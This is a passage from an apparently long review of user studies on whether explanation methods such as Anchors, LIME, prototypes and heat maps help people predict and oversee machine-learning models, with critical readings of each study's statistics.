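Participants said they found it hard to apply the explanations to new situations, and some wanted to know why a rule held. Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that people need more information about causes. This is plausible, but they did not test a causal explanation. Another possibility is that the advice was too easy to guess, since even the control group identified the decisive factor almost 70% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The experiment also had only about 15 people in each group, which gave it a good chance of detecting only differences of about one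 standard deviation or more, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement in prediction.

A second experiment tested 45 other people with a system whose advice was right only two-thirds of the time. In the learning phase, participants found out after each decision whether they had been correct, so they could learn when to ignore the advice. Explanations made them follow it more often, including when it was wrong, and did not significantly increase the number of correct decisions. The evidence that explanations made people follow the advice more often is much stronger for examples than for rules. The difference between the rule group and the control group only just reached significance (p = 0.049), after the researchers excluded one person in the rule group who had followed the advice a third of the time.

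Together, the two experiments show the same pattern that Röber and colleagues found for house prices. Explanations made people rely on the system more without reliably helping them predict what it would do.

### How Anchors finds a rule

Overseers can't always insist on a rule-based model. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) points out that almost no readable rule-based model is suitable for text or images, because there are too many possible features. The paper's method, also called Anchors, can take any model and, using only the ability to run it, find a rule that approximates its behavior near one input.

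Suppose that a model *f* classifies the film review "This movie is not bad" as positive. Call this review *x*. A rule *A* is a set of conditions that are all true of *x*, such as containing the words "not" and "bad". The method also needs a distribution *D* of altered versions of *x*. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues create these by replacing some words with similar words of the same part of speech. Two quantities then describe the rule:

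precision(A) = probability that f(z) = f(x), for z drawn from D among the versions that satisfy A

coverage(A) = probability that z satisfies A, for z drawn from D

The rule is an anchor if its precision is at least a threshold τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. Computing the exact precision is usually impossible, so they estimate it from samples and require

P(precision(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

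with δ = 0.05. The search proceeds as follows:

1. Start with an empty rule, which applies to every input.
2. Make candidate rules by adding one condition that is true of *x*.
3. Estimate each candidate's precision by running the model on altered inputs that satisfy it, with more samples for the candidates that are hardest to rank.
4. Keep the ten best candidates, and extend each by one more condition.
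5. Continue until no candidate could improve on the coverage of the best anchor so far, and return that anchor.

*MAnchors* (2025), a method for speeding up the search, defines the result the same way. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the default software for text instead returns the shortest rule that is precise enough, because shorter rules tend to have more coverage.

A long enough rule always exists, because a rule that lists every feature of *x* applies only to inputs identical to *x*. Near a decision boundary, the rule can be almost that narrow. In one example, a model gave a man a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, and the anchor needed nine conditions, including his age band, race and occupation. Such a rule hardly helps people predict what the model will say about anyone else, but an overseer can infer from its length that small changes could reverse the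 decision.

### What the guarantee covers

The precision guarantee applies only to inputs drawn from *D*. For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the features named in the rule and take the rest of the row from a validation dataset. When debt is 30, the loan model from earlier refuses everyone whose income is below 35. If the dataset comes from a branch where 97% of applicants earn less than that, a rule based on high debt has a precision of 0.97 and qualifies as an anchor. At a richer branch, where only 60% earn less than 35, the same rule would have a precision of 0.60. The model is the same at both branches, so an overseer could not discover the lower precision by checking whether the model had changed.

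Precision is also an average, so a rule with a precision of 0.97 can still be wrong about every member of a particular group. At the poorer branch, for example, the rule is wrong about every applicant with an income of 35 or more and right about everyone else.

This way of sampling does have an advantage over observing past decisions, because it in effect intervenes on the input. Anchors would keep the postcode and fill in finances from applicants elsewhere, and the model would approve many of the resulting applications, showing that the postcode rule doesn't hold.

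However, mixing features can produce inputs that would never occur. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) notes that Anchors treats the words of a text as independent of each other. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a system that answers questions about pictures, and one of their altered questions asked what toenail was paired in a flowchart. The system answered "dog", as it did to many questions about that picture that began with "what". This reveals something about the system, but high precision on such questions doesn't ensure high precision on questions people would ask.

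### Letting people skip questions

Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with LIME, a feature-attribution method, by testing 26 students who had studied machine learning. The students predicted the outputs of a model that classified people's incomes, a model that predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested, and a system that answered questions about pictures. They made predictions before seeing explanations and again afterwards.

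The instructions were to answer only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". Ribeiro and colleagues report the percentage of questions answered and the percentage of those answers that were right. Multiplying the two gives the approximate results for every 100 questions, after one explanation:

| Task | No explanation: right / wrong / skipped | LIME: right / wrong / skipped | Anchor: right / wrong / skipped |
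| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 44 / 36 / 20 | 61 / 28 / 11 | 43 / 0 / 57 |
| Rearrest | 53 / 11 / 36 | 54 / 1 / 45 | 24 / 1 / 75 |
| First picture | 24 / 15 / 60 | 41 / 30 / 29 | 30 / 2 / 68 |
| Second picture | 21 / 10 / 69 | 41 / 13 / 46 | 27 / 0 / 73 |

People who saw anchors were very rarely wrong, but they skipped most of the questions. In all four tasks, they gave fewer right answers than people who saw LIME, and in the rearrest task they gave fewer than people with no explanation. They were faster, and 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors.

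The advantage of anchors in precision was less clear after a second explanation. In the income task, people with two anchors answered 62% of the questions and got 87% of those right, while people with two LIME explanations answered 79% and got 90% right. In the rearrest task, people with two anchors were still much more precise, with 96% of their answers right compared with 73% for LIME.

These scores are open to Hase and Bansal's objection that letting participants skip questions makes narrow rules look more helpful than they are. In their own test, which required an answer to every question, anchors produced no statistically reliable gain. They also point out that Ribeiro and colleagues' participants could do well by guessing the true answer, because the test didn't include equal numbers of cases that the model got right and wrong.

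The objection is sound for a study that aims to measure how much people know about a model. However, an overseer may reasonably prefer a skipped forecast to a wrong one, depending on how bad each is. In the income task, using anchors instead of LIME led to 46 more skipped questions and 28 fewer wrong answers per 100. If the overseer has to run one extra test of the model for each skipped forecast, anchors are the better choice when a wrong forecast is more than 46 / 28, or about 1.6, times as bad as running a test. For the two pictures, the thresholds are about 1.4 and 2.2. In the rearrest task, anchors added about 30 skipped questions per 100 and prevented only about half a wrong answer, so a wrong forecast would have to be about 60 times as bad as running a test. This figure is very uncertain because it depends on a small difference in errors.

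Skipping is useful when the overseer can test the input or send it to someone else, as when approving a model's actions one by one. It is less useful before a release, when the overseer must make one decision that covers all future inputs. A single anchor usually doesn't apply to most of those inputs. In tests with simulated users, the average anchor covered 1% to 29% of the test cases, depending on the model and dataset. A varied set of anchors covers more, and ten well-chosen ones covered about half of the cases for one of the rearrest models.

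People using a rule may also fail to skip inputs they should, because an unfamiliar input can still meet the rule's conditions. A shipping company with debts of 40 million satisfies "debt above 25", so a reader who trusts the rule will confidently predict a refusal, even though nobody has tested the model on a company. The nine-condition anchor would exclude nearly all such cases, but only because it excludes nearly all inputs. For people to skip unusual inputs reliably, the rule would need another condition describing the inputs used to check it.

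### Rule sets on shifted data

A set of rules for the whole model can cover more inputs. Verma and Gupta (2021), in *Information-theoretic Evolution of Model Agnostic Global Explanations*, build such a set with a method called MAGIX. It uses LIME to find conditions that matter for individual decisions, then combines them into rules with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm repeatedly mixes candidate rules and favours those that give the most information about the model's output. For a model that classifies mushrooms, one rule was that a mushroom with no odour is edible.

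Verma and Gupta tested rule sets on three kinds of data. For the first, they sampled rows from data held back for testing. For the second, they made artificial rows by drawing each feature separately, according to how often its values occur, which breaks the correlations between features. For the third, they drew each feature uniformly from its possible values, which made rare values as common as any other.

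The users in these tests were simulated. A fixed procedure found the most precise rule that applied to each input and used it to predict the model's output. If no rule applied, the prediction counted as a failure. With 20 rules per set, the percentages of correct predictions for the mushroom model were:

| Source of the rules | Ordinary rows | Features drawn separately | Features drawn uniformly |
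| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAGIX | 97 | 72 | 31 |
| Anchors | 100 | 49 | 38 |
| Decision tree trained to imitate the model | 93 | 74 | 64 |

The decision tree did worst on ordinary mushrooms and best on both kinds of unusual ones. Someone who chose a rule set by its accuracy on ordinary mushrooms would therefore not have picked the best one for unusual mushrooms.

The model has only two outputs, "edible" and "poisonous", so random guessing would score about 50%. MAGIX could have scored 31% because its rules were usually wrong or because they often didn't apply. The combined score doesn't separate these cases, although a wrong prediction would be much more harmful to an overseer than no prediction. A real person might do better than the simulated user by noticing that a mushroom is strange, or worse by misapplying a rule.

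The size of the drop varied widely between datasets. For a model that rates cars, MAGIX scored between 93% and 94% on all three kinds of data. The car dataset contains every possible combination of its six features, so drawing feature values at random produces no new combinations, and the stable score doesn't show that MAGIX is robust. Most real datasets contain only a small fraction of the possible combinations, so the mushroom results are more relevant to an overseer.

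Verma and Gupta attribute the drops to rules that describe patterns in the data that the model doesn't use. In their example, a lending model depends on which state customers live in, but a rule about age fits equally well because the older customers all live in California.

Their remedy is to run the model on artificial rows and include its outputs when building the rules. For a model of basketball players, this raised the MAGIX score on uniformly drawn data from 72% to 89%. For a model trained on the Statlog dataset, the score fell from 33% to 19%. They also report a large improvement on the mushroom dataset, but the printed scores for the mushroom and car datasets are identical to two decimal places, so at least one set is probably a copying error. The artificial rows came from the same two procedures as the shifted test data, so the improvements were shown only for kinds of unusual input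 that had been anticipated.

Rule sets in practice can be much longer than 20 rules. A digital marketing platform runs MAGIX daily and gives its customers reports averaging close to 300 rules, which predict the model's output 71% of the time. Marketers at one financial company scan these reports for rules that break the law or contradict expert knowledge, and switch the model off if they find any. This is a sensible use of an incomplete explanation, because one bad rule is enough reason to investigate. Finding no bad rules is weaker evidence that the model is safe, since the rules fail to predict its output 29% of the time.

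## Tests of attributions, prototypes and decision boundaries on learned models

Verma and Gupta built their rules from LIME's attribution scores, but people can also read those scores directly. Hase and Bansal compared LIME with Anchors, prototypes and decision-boundary paths in an experiment that later researchers have mostly copied or reacted against. Hase and Bansal's target models, like those in most later studies, were classifiers far smaller than today's language models.

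### How the methods work

LIME starts from one input, such as a film review, and makes many altered copies of it, for instance by removing words at random. It runs the target model on each copy and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. For a review with *k* words, the fitted model is

f(z) ≈ b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_k z_k

where f(z) is the target model's probability that the review is positive, and each z is 1 if the copy keeps that word and 0 if it doesn't. The weights w are the attribution scores, and b is a baseline.

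Hase and Bansal limited LIME to five words per review. For a review of a film about teenage boys, the weights were +0.15 for "look", +0.10 for "best", −0.08 for "teenagers", −0.12 for "they" and −0.18 for "cynical". They sum to −0.13. Adding the baseline of 0.54 gives 0.41, so the review counts as negative.

LIME's weights are only meant to hold near the explained input. LIME would do unusually well on the loan model because that model's boundary is straight. If the altered applicants varied in income and debt independently and by similar amounts, the weight on income would be about twice as large as the weight on debt and opposite in sign, which is correct for every applicant. If the boundary were curved, the weights would be wrong for applicants further from the one being explained.

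A prototype explanation accounts for a decision by pointing to a similar known case. It requires a special kind of model, in which a neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, z, and compares it with stored prototypes, p:

similarity = exp(−‖z − p‖²)

The similarity between an input and a prototype is 1 for a perfect match, 0.37 at a distance of 1 and 0.02 at a distance of 2. The model chooses the class of the nearest prototype. The explanation shows that prototype, the class score, and up to six features that contributed most to the match. The method scores a word by blanking it out and measuring how much the similarity falls.

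A prototype model can reuse most of an existing network, but it replaces the final step, so an overseer who wants prototype explanations has to accept a model whose outputs may differ from the original's. In Hase and Bansal's tests, the prototype models were only slightly less accurate than the ordinary networks, at 80.6% versus 80.9% on reviews and 81.9% versus 83.5% on incomes.

A decision-boundary path is a counterfactual explanation with intermediate steps. Hase and Bansal built one as follows:

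1. Make 10,000 altered versions of the input and run the model on each.
2. Keep those that receive the opposite output.
3. Choose the one with the fewest changes, breaking ties by how similar it looks to the network.
4. Put the changes in order, at each step making the remaining change that moves the model's score least.

The reader sees the score after each step, for up to four steps. In one example, a positive review called a film "bittersweet", "simple in form" and "rich with human events". Replacing "bittersweet" with "sappy", "form" with "link" and "rich" with "unique" made the output negative.

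### Hase and Bansal's experiment

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They predicted the outputs of two kinds of classifier. One classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 from tabular data such as education and occupation. Some students took part twice, for a total of 39 tests and 2,166 predictions.

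In forward simulation, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In counterfactual simulation, they saw an input, the model's output and an altered version of the input, and predicted the output for the altered version. They did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

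The design included four safeguards:

- Test inputs were separate from explained inputs. Otherwise a student could simply read the output off LIME's total.
- Students' accuracy after seeing unexplained examples served as the baseline.
- The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so guessing the true answer gave no advantage. For altered inputs, the output changed half of the time.
- Students had to answer every question.

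The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after students saw each kind of explanation. The composite explanation combined the other four. The first two columns pool both tests, and the last two pool both kinds of data, so each prediction counts in two columns.

| Explanation | Tabular data | Text | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
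| LIME | +11.25 | +0.99 | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchors | +5.01 | +1.71 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Prototype | +1.68 | +3.68 | −2.64 | +9.53 |
| Boundary path | +5.27 | −1.93 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Composite | +0.33 | +3.80 | −2.07 | +7.36 |
| *Accuracy before explanations* | *70.74%* | *62.67%* | *69.71%* | *63.13%* |

Only LIME on tabular data (p = 0.014) and prototypes in counterfactual simulation (p = 0.032) produced statistically significant changes. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people see them next to the input in question.

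Both results are weaker than they look, because the table contains 20 comparisons. If no explanation had any effect, about one of the 20 would still be significant by chance at the usual threshold of 0.05. Neither result is significant after dividing that threshold by the number of comparisons, whether we count all 20 (0.0025) or only the ten in one grouping (0.005).

The null results are also weak. The 95% interval for LIME on tabular data runs from about 2 to 20 points, and the interval for Anchors from about −4 to 14. LIME's estimate is 6 points higher than Anchors', but the interval for that difference is very roughly −6 to 19, so the experiment doesn't show that LIME is better. For boundary paths on text, the interval runs from −15 to 11, which is compatible with considerable harm or benefit.

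The order of the rounds is also a problem. Everyone first made predictions without explanations, then saw the same 16 examples again with explanations before the second round of forward simulation. Some of any improvement could therefore come from practice, since no group saw the examples again without explanations. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) criticize the design for this in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* and instead assign different people to each condition. Practice should affect all five kinds of explanation about equally, so it is a bigger problem for measuring the gains than for comparing methods.

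An experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues gives some support to the LIME result on tabular data. Their students also gave more right answers with LIME, on the same income data and network design. The experiment didn't control for students guessing the true answer instead of predicting the model's, so the two experiments have different weaknesses.

Students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output, on a seven-point scale. LIME and the composite had among the highest ratings, though the composite didn't reliably help students predict outputs. In the counterfactual test, Hase and Bansal checked whether students were right more often after explanations they had rated highly. For text, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range for tabular data was similar. Ratings may have a small relationship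 with accuracy, but they couldn't replace testing students' predictions.

In one test item, a positive review said that a film "pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two". The altered version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and made two other small changes. LIME gave "funny" and "moment" large positive weights and "sucks" a modest negative one, so a reader could infer that the model's output would stay positive. Five of six students predicted this after seeing LIME or prototype explanations, up from three.

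In the other item, the altered "bittersweet" review began with "teary" instead, and the model's prediction became negative. The Anchors rule only required the review to contain "bittersweet", so it no longer applied. LIME's weights were all below 0.04, with a baseline of 0.91, wrongly suggesting that no single word mattered much. Only 7 of 13 students predicted the model's output correctly. Altered sentences like this one also read strangely ("vibrant with devoid events"), so Hase and Bansal's text results are partly about inputs that no reviewer would write.

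### A repeat with detectors of machine-written text

*An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) adapted the forward simulation test for three models that classify documents as written by ChatGPT or a person. The 36 participants had studied computer science. Each saw explanations from one of three methods: LIME, Anchors, or SHAP, an attribution method that averages a feature's effect over different combinations of the other features.

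Accuracy fell from 74.1% to 64.4% with LIME. It barely changed with Anchors (69.4% to 69.9%) and rose slightly with SHAP (75.5% to 77.8%), though neither change was significant. Participants nevertheless rated LIME the most useful of the three.

Automated checks suggest why LIME did badly. When Schoenegger and colleagues ran it repeatedly on the same document, the explanations agreed only slightly better than chance. They also made documents by mixing sentences from ChatGPT and from people, and checked whether the highest-scoring word came from the kind of writer the detector had named. It did in 55% of documents with LIME, 57% with random scores and 69% with SHAP. LIME's explanations, which people liked best, were therefore poor accounts of how the detectors worked.

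The reported p-value of 0.006 overstates the evidence of harm. Each method had only about 12 participants, and the significance test treats each answer as independent, although answers from the same person are probably correlated. Hase and Bansal avoided this problem by resampling people as well as questions. Schoenegger and colleagues also didn't test prototypes or tabular data, so their study doesn't show whether either of Hase and Bansal's positive results would replicate.

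### Editing an input is easier than predicting its output

Some of Hase and Bansal's students said they couldn't remember what they had learned by the time they had to make predictions. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid this problem by giving a test question after every two training examples. They also let participants edit the training inputs and watch the model's output, confidence and highlighted words update as they typed.

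The 173 participants worked with models that detect fake hotel reviews. People can detect these fakes only about 60% of the time, so they bring little useful knowledge to the task. One model was linear, with a weight for each word, and the other was BERT, a 2018 language model, adapted for classification. Participants guessed the model's output for each review, then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the model's confidence without changing what the review said about the hotel. Over 90 minutes, a typical participant saw outputs for about 225 different texts.

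Participants saw explanations only during their training phase. The most elaborate explanations for BERT came from a linear model that Arora and colleagues trained to imitate BERT on 13,700 other reviews. Some participants saw highlights based on the linear model's word weights, and others also saw a list of the 20 words most indicative of each class.

| Explanation of BERT seen in training | Guessed BERT's output correctly | Reversed the output by editing, in the test | Average fall in confidence, in the test |
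| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| Integrated gradients, another attribution method | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| Weights from the imitation | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| Weights and word lists from the imitation | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses about the output, even for the linear target model, where accuracy was 53.1% without explanations and 54.5% when people saw the model's own weights. But the weights and word lists from the model that imitated BERT made people much better at changing BERT's output, including on later reviews shown without explanations.

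The arithmetic of a linear model accounts for much of this difference. In the LIME example above, the total was 0.41 and the weight on "cynical" was −0.18, so if the weights are right, deleting the word raises the total to 0.59 and makes the prediction positive. An editor only needs to know which way one word pushes the output, but a predictor has to add up the effects of all the words in a new review, most of which weren't in the explained ones. The linear model that imitated BERT matched it on 88% of reviews, so a person who could do its sums would have been right that often. People who had seen its weights and most telling words were right about 56% of the time.

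This makes attributions more promising for an overseer judging how easily someone could manipulate a model than for one forecasting its behaviour. The choice of method matters even for manipulation, because participants often edited the words LIME highlighted, but those edits lowered BERT's confidence less than edits to words highlighted by the other methods.

The benefit for the linear model also faded once the explanations were removed. During training, participants who saw its weights reversed 37% of the outputs, compared with 8% for those without explanations, but in the test the figures were 16% and 15%. Arora and colleagues report that test edits lowered confidence by about 3 points more for participants who had seen the weights, but the 95% interval just includes zero. An overseer can keep an explanation on screen while editing an input, but can't consult an attribution for a new input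 before forecasting the model's response, because producing the attribution requires running the model on that input, which reveals the output.

### Heat maps for images

An attribution for an image is usually a heat map that marks the regions that most influenced the output. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) tested such maps on a model that answers questions about pictures. Each of the 280 participants worked with one question, such as "Is it raining?", and 100 pictures. They predicted either whether the model would answer correctly or exactly what it would answer.

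Some participants were shown what the model did after each of their first 50 predictions. In the next 50, without feedback, they predicted the model's exact answer 51% of the time, compared with 21% for people who had received no feedback. They had learned, for instance, that the model nearly always answers "no" when asked whether it is raining, and that its counts of people are unreliable. Accuracy at predicting whether the model would be right rose from about 63% to 76%.

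Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested maps of the model's attention, maps from a method called Grad-CAM, and bars showing the model's confidence in its top five answers. These explanations made no significant difference to how well people predicted the model, with or without feedback. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

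The Grad-CAM maps did contain useful information. A small neural network trained on the questions and maps predicted the model's failures with 73% accuracy, whereas one trained on the questions and ordinary image features reached 65%. Both networks learned from far more examples than any participant saw. Someone with only 50 examples may therefore predict best by looking at the model's outputs, at least when the new inputs resemble those examples. Participants who had feedback were predicting answers to the same question they had practised on, so the new inputs were very similar to the practice ones.

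Colin and colleagues found that heat maps can help, depending on the images. They recruited 1,150 people to predict three classifiers:

- The first distinguished huskies from wolves, but because of its training images it relied on the background, such as snow or grass.
- The second distinguished two families of plants from pictures of leaves.
- The third distinguished kit foxes from red foxes in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

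Participants studied 15 pictures in three batches. They saw the classifier's output for each picture, usually with a heat map, and after each batch they predicted its outputs for seven new pictures. They could look back at the training pictures, but the test pictures had no maps. The classifier was wrong about half the dog and fox pictures. One control group saw maps of whatever tends to catch the eye, which were unrelated to the classifier.

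The table gives average accuracy over the three batches. An asterisk marks a significant improvement over having no map.

| Heat map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Saliency | 65.6% | 84.8%* | 60.0% |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | 83.4%* | 58.7% |
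| SmoothGrad | 74.0%* | 85.0%* | 55.6% |
| Occlusion | 74.9%* | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5%* | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM produced a gain of about 21 points for the dogs, one of the largest from any explanation in a user study. No method helped for the foxes, and Grad-CAM had the lowest average, though the differences weren't significant.

Colin and colleagues considered three possible reasons for the failure on foxes: similarity between the regions highlighted in the two classes, complexity of the maps, and unfaithfulness to the classifier. The highlighted regions did look more alike across the two classes for foxes than for the other images. A viewer who sees snow highlighted behind one animal and grass behind another can tell what the classifier is using, but a viewer who sees the ears highlighted on both foxes still doesn't know what about the ears matters. The fox maps weren't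 noticeably more complicated than the others. A standard measure of faithfulness didn't predict which maps helped, and if anything the more faithful maps were less useful.

This is the difference between "feet" and "pointy feet" in Williams and Lombrozo's robot experiment. The explanation is convincing, but the evidence comes from only three sets of images, which also differ in other ways.

### Later image studies

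Two groups have since used Colin and colleagues' procedure to test concept explanations, which try to show what the classifier is responding to as well as where. *CRAFT* (2022) describes a method that collects image fragments a network responds to in the same way, so that viewers can see what they have in common. People who saw these explanations predicted the husky and wolf classifier's answers with an average accuracy of 94.5%, 1.53 times that of people without explanations. Accuracy was 1.15 times the baseline on leaves and again below it on foxes. The heat-map figures in the same comparison came from Colin and colleagues, so they don't replicate the earlier heat-map results.

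The large gain didn't recur in a test with 465 people reported in *VisionLogic* (2025), where accuracy with CRAFT on huskies and wolves was 0.89 times the baseline. The paper's own method finds what an internal feature of the network depends on by blurring parts of an image until the feature switches off. With this method, accuracy was 1.25 times the baseline on huskies and wolves, a significant gain, and 1.10 times on otters and beavers, which replaced the leaves. On foxes it was 0.98 times the baseline, and no other method beat the baseline there either.

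The images weren't identical to the earlier ones, and people without explanations correctly predicted the fox classifier's output 86% of the time in the *VisionLogic* test, compared with 60% in Colin and colleagues' test. This could account for some of the difference in CRAFT's results. Each new method did best in a test run by its inventors. The most consistent finding is that attributions and concept explanations did not help people predict classifications of foxes in any of these tests.

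### People with machine-learning experience

Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) recruited 43 people with some machine-learning experience for *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, because online participants may not know how to read a heat map. In one task, participants predicted whether a classifier would still label a picture as containing a train or bus after about a third of it was blurred. In the other, they chose which of two classifiers was more likely to classify a picture correctly.

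On the blurring task, accuracy was 57% without explanations and between 58% and 65% with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM, depending on the method and on whether participants also had maps during the test. None of these differences was significant. On the choice task, accuracy was 68% for people who saw no maps. With SmoothGrad, it was 80% when people saw maps only in training and 49% when they also saw them in the test. The fall to 49% was not quite significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.010 against a threshold of 0.0083).

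Im and colleagues also made artificial maps designed to help as much as possible. For the choice task, the difference between the two classifiers' maps always revealed the right answer. Participants shown these maps were right only 76% of the time, which wasn't significantly better than having no map. They interpreted the highlighting in many different ways and didn't discover the simple rule behind it.

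The groups had only about six people each, so the study could easily have missed a useful gain. Participants' written descriptions are more informative. In the blurring task, the classifier's output didn't change for pictures in which it had found no train or bus. Five of the six people without explanations mentioned this pattern, compared with one in eight of those who saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps. Some of the others wrote about viewing angles or streaks of similar colour. The maps may have distracted people from a pattern visible in the outputs.

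### When attributions help

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, used a task in which prior knowledge could not help. Their 200 participants saw wavy lines that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. Each line contained one added peak (class A) or valley (class B), hidden among random peaks and valleys of about the same size. A heat map marked where the added feature was, but participants had to work out for themselves that its direction determined the class. They had 20 practice lines with feedback, then 20 test lines without it.

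People given perfectly placed maps averaged 69% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. They split into those who did very well and those who stayed near chance, and only 14 of the 51 could describe the rule afterwards. Average accuracy was 62.5% when the map overlapped the true location by 85%, 54% at 70% overlap, and 52.5% at 55% overlap. Nobody scored above 75% at the two lowest overlaps. The study had no group without maps, so a simulatability gain can't be calculated. It still shows that many people can be unable to predict a very simple system even with a correct map, and that a moderately inaccurate map can be almost useless.

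This helps explain why attributions did better for huskies than for foxes or fake reviews. Viewers already know what snow is and can easily guess how a classifier might use it. A highlighted "My" in a hotel review means little to someone who doesn't know that the model treats mentions of family as a sign of a fake. The gain for huskies was so large because people without maps expected the classifier to rely on the animal, and the maps corrected this one mistake, which had affected many predictions.

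The number of features also matters, because people have to combine their effects. Arora and colleagues describe a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others (2021) in which people could predict the output of a linear model of property values when it had two features but not eight. Im and colleagues note that an earlier positive result for LIME came from a study whose counterfactual task had only two variables. Hase and Bansal's LIME explanations showed five features at a time.

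Feature weights also carry over from one input to another more easily in tabular data than in text. Every person in the income data has an education and an occupation, so a weight learned from one person is relevant to the next. In text, a weight on "cynical" is relevant only to reviews that contain the word, and its effect may depend on the words around it. This may be why LIME did better on tables than on text in Hase and Bansal's experiment, though their confidence intervals are too wide to be sure of the difference.

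Most of the conditions that make attributions a poor basis for prediction apply to language models, since a prompt may contain thousands of words whose effects depend on one another. Poché and colleagues cite early results consistent with this, in which attributions put into words helped predictors much less than the models' own step-by-step reasoning did. An overseer can still use an attribution to check a specific suspicion, such as whether a classifier relies on the snow in an image. Using attributions to forecast outputs is reasonable when every input has the same few familiar features and the overseer has tested some forecasts against the model's actual outputs.

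## People overseeing models on unusual inputs and in working tasks

People who oversee a model usually have to predict its output and notice when it is wrong, and they often have to make a final decision that takes it into account. These are separate abilities. For example, someone who knows the loan formula can correctly predict that the model will approve an applicant with income 300 and debt 30, yet miss that a clerk typed an extra zero, so the real income is 30 and approving the loan is a mistake.

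Experiments with unusual inputs or professional users mostly measure how well people detect errors or what final decisions they make. These experiments are closer to real oversight than tests with film reviews or pictures of foxes, but few ask people to predict what the model will do.

### What people expect without an explanation

People form expectations about a model as soon as they see a few of its answers, and an explanation is useful only if it improves on those expectations. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured these expectations for language models. Online participants read a question and estimated how likely a model was to answer it correctly. Then they saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from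 79 tasks, including mathematics, law and logic puzzles.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimate. This is often sensible, since a correct answer about a television sitcom reveals little about a model's arithmetic. When people revised, they followed consistent patterns. Given one pair that changed people's minds and one that didn't, BERT, trained on most of the judgements, ranked the first higher 81% of the time. It also predicted that people would revise more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

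Vafa and colleagues then used BERT's estimates of people's beliefs to check how well those beliefs matched the performance of eight language models. If *b* is the probability that people give to a correct answer, the score is

score = (sum of b over right answers + α × sum of (1 − b) over wrong answers) / (number right + α × number wrong)

where α is the weight of a wrong answer relative to a right one. Someone who always gave a probability of 50% would score 0.5 for any α. With equal weights, scores ranged from 0.47 for Alpaca, a small model, to 0.57 for GPT-4. With α = 99, which suits a user who wants to be 99% sure before relying on the model, all eight models scored between 0.38 and 0.39. At that weight, the score is close to the average doubt people had about questions the model got wrong. They gave the models a little over a 60% chance of success on questions that the models in fact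 failed.

GPT-4 had the lowest score at this weight, and Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. The evidence for that ranking is weak, because GPT-4 scored only 0.013 below the best model and the comparison used 500 sampled pairs. The low scores for all eight models are more striking, and they probably reflect general optimism as well as faulty generalization, since in a random pair the answer people see usually has little to do with the question they are judging.

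People who saw a version of Llama 2 correctly track which position Claire was playing after some footballers swapped places became more confident that it could do the same for Alice, but it failed on that almost identical puzzle. A useful explanation would have to warn people about failures like this. The models date from 2023, so these particular failures are out of date. The participants also predicted only whether an answer would be right, which is easier than predicting the answer itself. Vafa and colleagues leave the question of whether explanations would improve such predictions to later research.

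### Apartments with too many bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured forecasting, error detection and final decisions in the same experiments. Their model estimated what apartments in a New York neighbourhood had sold for:

price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

In the first experiment, 1,250 people worked in five groups of about 250. One group saw this formula, and another saw a version with eight features. Two more groups learned which features the model used, two in one group and eight in the other, but not how it weighted them. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the four groups with a model saw the same price estimates from it.

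After ten practice apartments, participants with a model worked through 12 new ones. For each, they forecast the model's estimate, saw it, and then gave their own estimate of the selling price. The first ten apartments were ordinary. The last two had one bedroom but two or three bathrooms, and the model overvalued both because it ignores the number of bedrooms. It valued the two-bathroom apartment, which sold for $649,000, at $1.19 million. The researchers invented the three-bathroom apartment, which the model valued at about $1.5 million.

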